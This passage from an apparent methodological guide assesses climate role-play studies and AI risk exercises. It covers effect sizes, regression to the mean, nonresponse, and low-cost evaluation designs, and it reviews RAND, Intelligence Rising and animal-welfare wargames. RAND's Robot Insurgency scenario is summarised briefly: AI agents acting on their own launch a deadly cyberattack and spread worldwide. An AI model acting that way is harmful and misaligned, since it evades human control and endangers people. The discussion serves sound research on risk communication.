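| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intent to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By the usual convention, 0.3 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so these are small effects. They are still several times the 0.08 that Rode and colleagues found for climate messages. That comparison favors World Climate, however, because this study, unlike the message experiments, had no comparison group.

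In the study, 81% of respondents said their motivation to address climate change had increased, 40% "a lot" and 41% "a little". Another 14% said it had stayed high. Respondents answered this question only at the end, so it measures how much they thought they had changed. At least 839 people answered, so the 81% could represent as few as 680 of the 2,042 participants. The figure is a reasonable sign that people liked the game and felt moved by it, but the rise in measured intent from 0.81 to 0.85 is a more cautious guide to how much they changed.

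### Urgency, knowledge and intentions

Rooney-Varga and colleagues calculated how much each person had gained on each measure and checked which gains went together. People whose sense of urgency rose more also tended to show larger rises in intent. The standardised coefficient was 0.34, meaning that a person whose urgency gain was one standard deviation larger than another's typically had an intent gain about a third of a standard deviation larger. The coefficient for hope was 0.19. Gains in knowledge had no significant link with intent, although many organisers assume that people would act if they knew more.

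This fits the common experience of people who know about a risk and do nothing. But it doesn't prove that urgency causes action or that knowledge is useless. Participants reported their own urgency and intent on the same form, so someone who left enthusiastic could have marked both higher. Knowledge of impacts began at 0.89 and had little room to rise, which limited how strongly it could correlate with intent. People who learned more about impacts also gained more urgency, so knowledge could still affect intent indirectly. This suggests that organisers should keep the facts in an exercise and also give people a reason to care.

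### Americans opposed to market regulation

Americans who favour free markets are more likely than others to deny climate change, so the researchers looked separately at US participants who opposed government regulation of markets. The 162 with usable answers made up about 40% of the American sample. The share who attributed climate change mainly to humans rose from 65% to about 82%, and average urgency rose from 0.70 to 0.77. The effect size for urgency is 0.62 in the article's text but 0.50 in its table, and the published averages and standard deviations also imply 0.50.

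Rooney-Varga and colleagues say that after the game these participants no longer differed significantly from those who favoured regulation. Because they ran 104 tests, they counted a result as significant only if its *p*-value was below about 0.0005, rather than the usual 0.05. That is a sensible way to avoid false discoveries, but it makes real differences easy to miss. The gap in urgency after the game had a *p*-value of 0.004, which would be significant at the usual threshold. The gap in belief about human causes shrank from 21 percentage points to 9, and the gap in urgency from 0.06 to 0.03, so the two groups moved closer together but still differed.

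Before the game, these opponents of regulation felt only slightly less urgency than the other Americans. The result is good evidence that the game doesn't put off people with free-market views, but the developer in the coastal town would probably have scored well below 0.70.

Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues (2021) used a broader measure of political values in a later analysis, *Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action through the World Climate Simulation*. They surveyed 2,080 participants in the United States and compared "individualist-hierarchs", who value individual freedom, competition and clear social ranks, with "communitarian-egalitarians", who value interdependence and equality. The individualist-hierarchs began with less knowledge, urgency and intent to act, and they gained significantly more on every measure, most of all on urgency.

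Their political values shifted too, towards the communitarian-egalitarian side, with an effect size of 0.3. This would be remarkable for one game, but the detailed figures are a reason for caution. In slides with the same title, Rooney-Varga, Rath and colleagues sort participants by their values before and after the session. Of the 529 who began as individualist-hierarchs, 109 ended as communitarian-egalitarians, while 88 of the 572 who began as communitarian-egalitarians moved the other way. The net movement was 21 people out of 1,101, or about 2%. Many of those who switched were presumably close to the dividing line and answered a few questions differently the second time.

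### Regression to the mean

People's answers to a question about how concerned they are vary from day to day. The same person may choose 6 out of 10 after reading about a storm and 4 after a quiet week. If an organiser selects the people with the lowest scores, some will be truly unconcerned and others will have happened to answer low that day. When the organiser asks again, those others will tend to give their usual, higher answers, and the group's average will rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

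The size of the rise depends on the test's reliability, which here means how closely people's answers on two occasions correlate if nothing has changed their views. A reliability of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position exactly. If the population's average score is *m*, the reliability is *r* and a group scored *x* the first time, its expected score the second time is

*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*).

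If the average concern score is 6, the reliability is 0.7 and the organiser selects people who scored 3 on average, their expected score on a retest is 6 + 0.7 × (3 − 6) = 3.9. Their concern would appear to have risen by 0.9 points even if they had not taken part in any exercise.

The reverse happens at the top of the scale, so an exercise that raises everyone's concern by the same half a point will seem to affect people very differently:

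| First score | Retest with no exercise | Retest if the exercise adds 0.5 to everyone | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 4.4 | +1.4 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 8.1 | 8.6 | −0.4 |

An organiser who saw only the last column would draw two false conclusions: that the exercise was very effective with sceptics, and that it slightly reassured people who were already worried.

The 2018 World Climate study has this pattern. Average urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69 among the third of participants who began with the lowest scores (a large effect size of 0.86), and slipped from 0.88 to 0.87 among the top third. Rooney-Varga and colleagues concluded that the simulation worked well for people who began with little engagement, and attributed the flat result at the top to a lack of room to rise. But a ceiling on the scale doesn't explain why the top third's average fell slightly on all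 four measures that the researchers split into thirds. Regression to the mean would explain the falls.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much of the bottom third's gain was real. The overall average before the game was 0.74. If the reliability was 0.7, the bottom third would have risen to about 0.635 without any game, and the top third would have fallen to about 0.84. Compared with those figures, the bottom third gained 0.055 and the top third gained 0.03. The difference between the two groups' gains shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.02, and the ceiling could easily account for the rest.

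The true reliability could be higher than 0.7, because some people answered the two questionnaires only a few hours apart and probably remembered their first answers. With a reliability of 0.9, 0.085 of the bottom third's 0.10 gain would remain. So unconcerned participants probably gained something, perhaps about as much as everyone else, but the claim that they gained most is much less certain. The New England finding about people with less concern and the drop in confidence among its most confident participants are similarly uncertain.

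Regression to the mean doesn't threaten the results for whole samples, because nobody selected those people for their scores. It is also less of a problem for the opponents of regulation and the individualist-hierarchs, because the researchers chose them for their political views rather than low urgency. Their sense of urgency still had more room to rise than that of the people they were compared with. The shift in political values is more vulnerable to regression to the mean, because the researchers used the same measure to choose the group and to measure its change.

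Convenors who recruit through an attitude quota can easily make this mistake. The council in the coastal town might select residents who give flooding a low score on the reply form, then use that score as the "before" measure. Their average would rise before the exercise began. Asking again on arrival and using the second answer as the starting point removes most of the problem.

### Other explanations for the gains

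Neither project had a comparison group, so neither can separate the effect of the role-play from that of everything else that happened that day. In World Climate, the facilitator also gives a talk about climate change and shows slides of its likely effects. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suggest comparing the simulation with more traditional ways of explaining the subject. They also acknowledge that the first questionnaire could have influenced people by making them think about their feelings before the game began.

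Self-selection is a smaller worry here than usual. About 44% of the World Climate participants had to take part for a course or programme unrelated to climate change, and their gains were similar to those of volunteers. Required attendance brings in people who would never have accepted an invitation. But most of those required to attend were students, who are used to compulsory activities, and a hotel owner sent by her trade association may be less cooperative.

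However, completing the questionnaires was voluntary, even for people who had to play. Only 42% of participants provided a usable pair of questionnaires, and the rate ranged from 12% to 92% across sessions. People who thought the game was silly may have left without filling in the second one. Results were similar when the researchers excluded sessions with low response rates, but they could not measure changes in people who never answered. If nobody in the missing 58% changed, the average effect on urgency across all participants would fall from 0.38 to about 0.16.

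Participants may also have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. Some facilitators were the researchers themselves, and after two hours of trying to save the climate, participants could guess which answers would please them. One American participant reported, "I did convert some non-believers in my cohort!" But gains in urgency and intent were no larger in sessions run by the researchers than in those run by people who had learned the method online. A wish to please the researchers is therefore unlikely to explain all of the gains, though participants may have wanted to please whoever ran their session.

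The scores also do not show how long the changes lasted. World Climate participants answered the second questionnaire between a few minutes and several days after playing. In the New England interviews, held a month or more after the exercise, people still remembered it and could describe what they had learned, but this does not show that they were still worried.

Finally, the measure of intent was how likely participants said they were to reduce their carbon footprint, talk about climate change or take political action. People often don't do what they intend to do, and Rooney-Varga and colleagues say that someone still needs to check whether participants follow through.

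### An evaluation the council could afford

A local council can't run a research programme, but it can avoid several of these problems cheaply. Suppose the council in the coastal town has 60 volunteers for its Saltby exercise and can run it twice, with 30 people each time.

The council should first record, for each person it invites, whether they replied, any reason they gave for declining, whether they sent a deputy and whether they left early. If it also used the reply card to ask everyone, including those who decline, how concerned they are, it could see which views are missing. Suppose the council personally invites 50 unconcerned people, 5 come and 4 leave more concerned. It should report that number both as 80% of the unconcerned people who took part and as 8% of those it invited. Few people who decline will return a card, so the council could also put the same questions to a random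 sample of residents, as the Dover team did with its poll of 100.

The second step is to draw lots to decide which half of the volunteers attends in November and which half waits until May. Everyone answers the same questionnaire in October and again in April, before the second group has played. Regression to the mean and events that affect the whole town, such as a winter storm, will influence both groups. If unconcerned people in the November group rise from 3.0 to 4.6 and those in the waiting group rise from 3.0 to 3.9, the estimated effect of the exercise is the difference between the two gains, 0.7 points, rather than the full 1.6.

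The council should draw lots separately among concerned and unconcerned volunteers, so that each group includes both. It should count people in the group they were assigned to even if they don't turn up, because otherwise it will compare only the keenest members of the November group with the whole waiting group. It should also tell everyone about the lottery and the reason for it, since a distrustful resident who has to wait six months may suspect that the selection was rigged. The farmer shouldn't be in the lottery. If the council could vote on the flood defences before May, he needs a place in November, and the evaluators can leave his answers out of the comparison.

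Thirty people in each group will give only a rough estimate. If concern scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a reliability of 0.7, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.7 points. An effect the size of World Climate's, about 0.8 points on this scale, would be barely detectable. If each group contains six unconcerned people, the margin for them alone is about 1.6 points, too wide to be much use. People at the same table also influence each other, which widens the margins further. The best solution is for several towns to use the same questions and combine their results.

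The questionnaire needs separate questions for concern and trust, because the exercise could easily raise one and lower the other, and a single average score would hide the difference. For concern, the council could ask how much people worry about flooding in the town and where they would rank it among five local problems. For trust, it could ask how truthful they think the council is about flood risk, and whether they expect it to take account of what people like them say. Participants can also rate their trust in the other groups. The farmer may end the day as worried as before but a little less suspicious, which would be a success. The developer could become more worried and also more convinced that the council is working against him.

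As with the interviews beforehand, someone other than the council should collect the answers. Participants can write their own code on each form, such as two letters and a memorable date. The code is worth testing first. In World Climate, 62% of participants filled in the second questionnaire, but the researchers could match only 52% to a first one.

The April questionnaire also tests whether the effect has lasted, because the November group will have played five months earlier. The council can also record actions that take people a little effort. For example, it could offer everyone in both groups a free flood-risk inspection of their home or shop and count who books one. To measure distrust, it could note who accepts an invitation to the next meeting, or who rings the harbour engineer with a question instead of writing to the newspaper. Once the waiting group has played in May, there will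 be no comparison group, so any later survey can only show whether people have kept the views they had.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| September | The council records every invitation, reply and refusal, and writes down which flood decisions are open |
| October | An outside helper surveys all 60 volunteers, then draws lots |
| November | The first 30 play Saltby and answer a few questions before they leave |
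| April | The helper surveys both groups again and offers the inspections |
| May | The waiting group plays |
| The following November | The helper telephones participants and reads the council's minutes |

Decisions are harder to count than survey answers, but they matter more if the purpose was to improve a plan. Rumore and colleagues report that all four New England towns began to use the project's climate projections in their planning and zoning. *Role-Playing Game Effective for Climate Change Planning* (2016) reports that Cranston also put many of the findings into its natural hazards plan. But Cranston was updating that plan anyway, and Rumore and colleagues attribute the towns' progress to the whole two-year project, not just the role-plays.

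Before the exercise, the council can write down which decisions are open and what officials expect to do, which will make its own claims easier to check. A year later, the outside helper can compare that list with the minutes and ask officials what changed their minds, preferably without mentioning Saltby first. A decision to spend less should also count. If the exercise persuades councillors that one stretch of wall can safely wait ten years, they have learned something useful, even though nobody has become more worried.

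## Reaching unconcerned participants in AI risk exercises

Organisers who want to raise concern about AI need to know who is unconcerned, but published surveys give only a rough idea. In July 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. In 2024, a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates, and only about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares both results with its own survey. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

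These numbers don't identify unconcerned people very well. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and some of the 70% would no doubt prefer not to attend a workshop on the subject. A researcher who answers 5% could be alarmed, because a 1 in 20 chance of extinction is enormous, or could just mean "probably not". The surveys are also two or three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. An organiser in late 2026 should ask the invitees themselves how concerned they are.

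### Three reasons for low concern

It helps to ask separately when people expect AGI, how dangerous they think it would be, and where it comes among their other concerns. Suppose a regional health authority invites the directors of a hospital to an exercise on AI risk:

| Director | View | What she might say | What the exercise could offer her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | AGI is decades away | "They've promised this since I was at school" | A choice due now that will last for decades, such as a 25-year building contract |
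| Technology | AGI is close and will be safe | "If it misbehaves, we'll switch it off" | A scenario in which switching it off would close the operating theatres |
| Nursing | Other matters come first | "I have 40 vacancies" | A session on staffing, with AI as one of the things that could change it |

Evidence of rapid progress might persuade the finance director, but it would only encourage the technology director, who already expects AGI soon and looks forward to it. The nursing director may accept every claim about AI and still not attend the exercise.

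People can also disagree about what AGI is. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have reached it already. The players' advice to the US president depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought there was. If an organiser asks only "Are you worried about AGI?", two people can give the same answer but mean different things by AGI.

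### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. People answered the same anonymous survey on their phones before and after. It is rare for anyone to measure opinions about AI risk both before and after an event, though this one was a talk rather than a foresight exercise.

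Kestin and Soares could match the first and second answers of 89 people. These respondents' average estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose by only about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median crossed from the 40–60% range into the next one. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same range both times.

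| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. Experts changed their views least, presumably because they had already heard most of the arguments. Forecasters who debated AI risk at length in an adversarial collaboration also barely changed their views.

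The 15 people in this table who had heard only a little about AI risk were unfamiliar with the arguments but not necessarily unconcerned, so the table doesn't show that such events work best on unconcerned people. Before the talk, people's estimates of the risk had no significant link with how much they had heard, so the newcomers arrived roughly as worried as everyone else. Across the whole group, 93% already agreed that AI risk should be a global priority. An organiser can learn little from the talk about engaging the nursing director, who would not have gone.

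Because the audience selected itself, the 70% is almost useless as a guide to what people outside the room believe. Suppose 1,000 people receive the announcement, of whom 100 put the risk at 70% and 900 put it at 5%. If 30% of the worried people and 2% of the others attend, the audience is 30 worried people and 18 others. The median in the room is 70% before anybody has spoken, while the median among everyone invited is 5%. These figures are invented, but a talk with such a title will attract people in roughly this way.

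Half the audience did not complete the survey. Of the 89 people who answered after the talk, about 58 put the risk at 40% or more. If everyone else who attended had put it below 40%, the median for the whole audience would also have been below 40%. That assumption is extreme, but nobody knows what the others thought. Respondents also had to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded, which pushed their answers up. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had no such instruction, so comparing their 5% with the audience's 70% exaggerates the gap.

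The change in the newcomers' estimates is better evidence than the level of those estimates. Kestin and Soares did not choose the newcomers for their low first estimates, so regression to the mean is less of a worry here than in the climate role-plays. But they waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had heard beforehand, and someone who had just learned a lot might have rated their earlier knowledge lower. The study also had no comparison group, and Soares helped evaluate his own talk.

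The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But an hour with one speaker is weak grounds for greater certainty, so the increase could also be a warning sign. In Schoemaker's experiments, people who worked through several scenarios tended to give wider ranges afterwards. Organisers who want people to explore an uncertain future should therefore be somewhat concerned if participants' confidence rises.

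### Whom Intelligence Rising reached

Intelligence Rising, a role-play about a race to build advanced AI, had a better format for exploration but recruited mostly people near the field. It grew out of an unstructured exercise that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reported more than 30 events with an early version, for groups of 3 to 70 people.

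In the structured version, players form four teams: two states and two multinational technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which shows which advances depend on others. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the results using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. For example, a team that spends everything on research may be the first to develop a powerful system but have little left to protect it from theft.

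*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours on average. Players heard about the games by word of mouth. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI safety, governance or a related field, or were training to, so at most four could have been made up entirely of outsiders. Newcomers may well have joined the other games too, but someone who hears about a long game on AI risk from a friend in the field is probably already curious about the subject.

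This recruitment suited the game's original purpose better than its later one. In 2019, Avin and colleagues wanted to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore possible futures, so they needed people from the field. By 2025, the stated aims were exploration and raising awareness of catastrophic risks, which people in the field already study.

It is also hard to tell how much awareness the game raised. For the 2025 article, an outside specialist asked the three senior facilitators what they had learned. They mentioned the destabilising effects of races, the fragility of international agreements and the importance of cybersecurity. Facilitators who have watched dozens of games can notice patterns that a single player would miss, but they designed the game and can't report what players privately thought. Gruetzemacher and colleagues said an evaluation of the participants themselves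 was forthcoming.

### RAND's Infinite Potential games

RAND's games are much easier for a busy sceptic to join. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour exercises for ten to 16 people that require no preparation. The designers kept the format light so that they could repeat it with many groups. It also removes the most common excuse for declining, lack of time.

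Each game has two turns and is set 12 to 18 months ahead. In many, players act as the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, with the facilitator as national security adviser. A subject specialist briefs them and answers questions. They then discuss what is happening, compare options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action. The organisers choose players for their careers and knowledge, and some former officials play jobs they have held. The role-play is light, so nobody has to put on an accent or imitate the current office-holder.

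In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

The first turn works well for people who think rogue AI is science fiction. They can suspect China or terrorists, as many players did, and nobody has to argue with them. The second turn removes that option, so a sceptic has to accept the premise or dispute the scenario, and there are only two hours to get past the argument. Players also proposed several measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as stronger cyberdefences for power and water systems. An organiser with a sceptical group could spend longer on these measures, because people who think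 rogue AI is impossible can still want to protect those systems.

RAND has used this format often. Girven, one of the researchers who run the games, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of its simulations in the hundreds.

It is less clear how many players were unconcerned. For Robot Insurgency, the team began with current and former officials whose last office dealt substantially with AI policy. It then recruited from agencies with national security responsibilities that AGI might affect, followed by people recommended by invitees or RAND's AI experts and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Outside analysts had to be familiar with the subject. Only recruiting from the other agencies had much chance of reaching someone who rarely thought about AI.

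Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts, many from RAND. One run had a single government staff member and 11 analysts. Smith and colleagues group the players by employer and seniority, so readers can tell that some influential people attended, but not what they believed about AI when they arrived. A former deputy secretary, for example, could have been deeply worried about AI or have come as a favour to a colleague.

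RAND wanted to learn which issues, capabilities and plans the players would consider important in a crisis, and its note-takers recorded those. It wasn't trying to measure persuasion, so anyone who borrows the format to raise concern will need to add that measurement. Participants could fill out a card when they arrive, saying when they expect AGI, how dangerous they think it would be, and where it ranks among five problems in their own job. They could fill out the same card when they leave. Each card would take about two minutes.

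### AGI within somebody else's agenda

Other RAND games start closer to the everyday work of people outside AI policy. RAND ran 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026 using five scenarios, including one on European energy, one on energy and geopolitics on the Korean peninsula, and one on business and civil society. Some of the games took place outside the United States. RAND separately reviewed 17 games with a European location or scenario, some of which are also among the 26. An energy ministry official who would decline an exercise on AI catastrophe has a reason to attend one on energy.

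The economic games do something similar for people who work on tax, jobs or welfare. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games with former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI experts and think-tank researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could cope. They also warned that if companies produced more with fewer employees, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support.

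A treasury official can work on a scenario in which AI has already put people out of work without having any opinion about extinction. She might propose emergency spending powers that take effect when unemployment reaches a set level, which would also be useful in an ordinary recession. Her proposal doesn't show that she has become more worried about AI, because she was told to assume the job losses, and any warning she gives partly restates that assumption.

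RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another game, in which players act as national leaders who have to fit AGI into societies with economic, military and cultural problems of their own. This would probably appeal to diplomats and defence planners. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines interviews with observations from five tabletop exercises to identify what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks. Interviews are useful here because an executive who would never spend two hours in a crisis game may still give a researcher half an hour. For science policy, SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* advertises Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of AI in scientific research, in a session with speakers from Google DeepMind and a British government research agency.

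These games differ from the valley's water exercise, in which climate was only one of several drivers. In every Infinite Potential game, advances in AGI outpace governance, so AGI is part of the premise even when the subject is energy or tax. The hospital's finance director, who thinks AGI is decades away, would have to set that belief aside from the start.

An organiser could fix this by adding a scenario in which AI disappoints. In the energy game, a region might have built two gas power stations for data centres that never opened, leaving its households to pay for the stations. In the economic game, a city might have closed its nursing college because it expected machines to do nurses' work. Sceptics would have their own version of "Quiet Sea", the scenario in which Saltby paid for defences it didn't need. Enthusiasts would have to explain what they would regret in such a scenario.

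### An animal welfare wargame

Placing AI within another agenda can also let AI crowd out that agenda, the opposite of the risk in the valley, where a discussion of pipes could crowd out the climate. In September 2025, the organisation Sentient Futures invited 19 leaders of the animal movement to a wargame in Warsaw about AGI and animal welfare. The organisers picked people who could influence the movement's direction, and wanted to test whether its usual strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. This is a promising way to approach people with a strong cause of their own, because they consider what AI means for that cause.

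The organisers adapted the game from a tabletop exercise by the AI Futures Project, whose scenario AI 2027 describes a race to superintelligence. They first ran that exercise unchanged to learn the rules, then tried an animal welfare version at another event. For the Warsaw game, they gave players roles that matched their expertise, including governments, AI companies, meat producers, animal advocates, funders and the media. Everyone stayed in character for four rounds over three hours.

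The game opened in January 2029, with China rolling out an AI-controlled system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Advocates campaigned against the Chinese system in several African regions, but customers cared more that the chicken was cheap and easy to find. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for meat producers, and the strike succeeded for a while. Then American companies announced AGI, the employees became replaceable, and the government ordered the company to dismiss them.

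By the end, the United States and China were close to war. Governments cared about having enough food, and hardly anyone paid attention to animal welfare. One player said an earlier run had ended the same way. The organisers concluded that next time more of the players' actions should be about animals and fewer about the AI race.

They could read the result as evidence that a contest between great powers really would push animal welfare aside, and that may be true. But the rules came from a game about an AI race, and the players running governments and AI companies could change everyone else's situation in a single move. If several games built on the same rules end in the same confrontation, the rules are probably part of the cause. The casting also contributed, because every animal advocate who played a president or a chief executive spent the three hours thinking like one, which left fewer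 people to work out what an animal charity should do.

A simple remedy is for the facilitator to script the race instead of having participants play it out. The facilitator can announce the ban, the new farming system and the arrival of AGI at fixed times, while all 19 people play organisations like their own. They would miss the chance to see things from a rival's point of view, but they would have three hours for the decisions they will actually face. Players in RAND's games similarly respond to a crisis whose course the designers have already written.

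One player came away thinking that the movement had a rapidly closing chance to influence the future, another said that the animal groups had been badly underprepared, and a third said that the game had made them sad. These comments suggest that at least a few people became more concerned about AI, but there was no before-and-after survey, and people who spend an afternoon on a wargame about AGI probably already knew about the subject. An organiser should make sure that players leave with something they can do, so that they don't end up like the managers at Beta Co, who could see the danger but no way out.

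### Scenarios written by lay people

Unconcerned people who won't join a game may be willing to write a story. An organiser can recruit people from outside the field and ask each for a page about how AI could affect their life in ten years. A nurse might describe a shift on which software assigns the beds and nobody can explain why one patient has waited nine hours. Participants can write at home in half an hour, with no expert there to correct them. The organiser then sorts the stories by theme, and decision-makers discuss a selection in a workshop.

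Asking lay people to write about AI is a good way to learn what they would notice and mind, and it can broaden the agenda of a later exercise. But it's unreliable for estimating how likely anything is, and it tends to miss dangers that nobody has experienced. In climate exercises, local participants often favour current needs over long-term change. Lay people who write about AI will probably choose chatbots, jobs and fake videos over systems that escape human control.

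The organiser can change this by describing AGI in the instructions, but the stories will then mention AGI because the organiser did. One solution is to ask for two stories. The writers produce the first without a briefing, which shows what is on their minds. They then read a page about what more advanced systems might do, including a serious objection to that account, and write the second. If the nurse's second story is still about beds, the organiser learns that the briefing did not change the nurse's choice of subject.

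Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, so it makes sense to ask each person for one story about a future they would welcome and one about a future they would dread. The stories also can't replace meeting people. A hospital director who reads a nurse's story learns something about nurses, but the nurse learns nothing about the director and can't ask what will happen next.

### Stand-ins for people who are absent

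When the right people don't attend, most AI exercises ask somebody else to play them. Analysts at RAND have played cabinet secretaries, and animal advocates in Warsaw played governments and meat companies. Sentient Futures acknowledged that the quality of its game depended on how well players could adopt their characters' points of view. An analyst can probably guess what the Treasury would say about a cyberattack, but guessing what it would ignore is much harder, and an unconcerned official may respond to a crisis mainly by doing nothing for two weeks.

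As a cheaper stand-in, an organiser can describe the nursing director to a language model and ask how she would respond to an invitation, or have the model play her in a rehearsal. This can catch mistakes such as jargon or a date in the middle of the winter flu season. But models are trained on what people have written, and people who don't care about AI risk seldom write about it, while articulate sceptics have written a great deal. The simulated director may therefore argue very well against AGI when the real one would have ignored the invitation.

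The organiser could check the model's predictions by interviewing ten invitees and comparing their answers with what the model predicts from each person's job and background alone. If the model predicts arguments about AI and the invitees talk about vacancies, the organiser should believe the invitees. Predicting the average answer correctly isn't enough, because the organiser also needs to hear about the unusual objection that would keep one important person away.

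Whether stand-ins are useful depends on the purpose of the exercise. They can help test a plan if someone from the absent organisation checks the results. They cannot improve relations between two groups, because they cannot form relationships on other people's behalf. They also cannot make sceptics more concerned, because the real sceptics are not there to be persuaded.

### What carries over from climate work

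The conditional question needs little change for AI risk exercises. Suppose the hospital's rotas, drug orders and operating schedules depend on an AI system from one supplier. The facilitator can ask the directors, "If the system stopped at six in the morning, what would you need by noon?" They can answer without knowing whether the cause was a bad update, a bankruptcy, criminals or an AI agent acting on its own.

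The exercise should then include a choice that depends on the contested risk, or it will only cover software maintenance. For example, a second digital copy of the system might cost £100,000 a year and save £5 million in a failure. It would be worth buying if the chance of a failure were above 2% a year (£100,000 ÷ £5 million). If all the directors expected ordinary failures at a rate of 5% a year, they would agree to buy it, whatever they thought about AGI.

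But the copy is no help if something has spread through the hospital's network and damaged the copy too. A paper system with trained staff would cost another £150,000 a year and save the same £5 million in such a case, so it's worth having if the annual chance is above 3%. The technology director, who trusts AI, counts only attacks by criminals and puts the chance at 1%. A colleague who also worries about uncontrolled AI agents puts it at 6%. They now know that their disagreement affects only the decision about the paper system, and the group can spend its time on that.

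Other parts of the climate methods need more adjustment. The Wyoming workshops began with people's own memories of drought and a graph of 100 years of local weather. Few towns have a comparable record of harm from AI, and the nursing director can't learn anything about her wards from a graph of what AI systems can do. The nearest equivalent may be a day when the computers failed, which most hospital staff can describe in detail, including who found the old paper forms. The comparison is imperfect because a broken computer doesn't try to achieve anything, and remembering that day may reassure people that they would cope again.

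The probabilities are also more disputed. A flood engineer can show tide records to someone who doubts the maps, and players in World Climate can change the assumptions of a tested climate model and run it again. Designers of AI games have no equivalent model. In Intelligence Rising, the technology tree and the facilitator's judgement determine how fast AI advances, so a player who objects is arguing with a person's opinion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that wargames sometimes use a separate team of adjudicators to prevent scepticism about the facilitator. For a doubtful audience, at least one adjudicator should share the doubts. The organiser could also let each table choose a slow, medium or fast pace of progress, then compare the outcomes.

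Exercises on AI also go out of date quickly. RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 and early 2026, which was the near future when its players met but has now passed. A sceptic who receives the same briefing today can point out that the insurgency didn't happen. A council can reuse a flood scenario for ten years with small changes, but an AI scenario needs a review before every run, preferably by one person who expects rapid progress and one who doesn't. Fast change also makes a waiting group more important in the evaluation, because a major AI incident between two surveys could raise everybody's concern, whether or not they had taken part.

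Finally, many of the people who organise or pay for AI exercises are known for their views on AI risk. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone. RAND's donors for Robot Insurgency included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But a suspicious invitee who recognises the names may see the exercise as part of a campaign. Having an AI company host instead would raise a different suspicion, since the company has products to sell.

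The Wyoming researchers could rely on Extension staff whom ranchers had known for years. An organiser of an AI exercise needs a similarly trusted host. For the hospital, this might be a professional body for nurses or the health authority's emergency planners. For officials, it can be a government department. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, came out of a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, co-hosted the exercise with people from government, academia and business. An official who would ignore a letter from an AI safety charity is likely to answer one from that office. The invitation should still disclose who is paying and why.

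## Working with disagreement and distrust in AI risk exercises

People who already care about AI can be as hard to bring together as people who never think about it. Some disagree about how dangerous AI is but are willing to argue about it at length. Others suspect that their fellow participants are protecting a product, a funder or a country. Careful argument does little to remove suspicion, so an organiser needs to know whether the group's problem is disagreement or distrust.

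### Twenty-two forecasters

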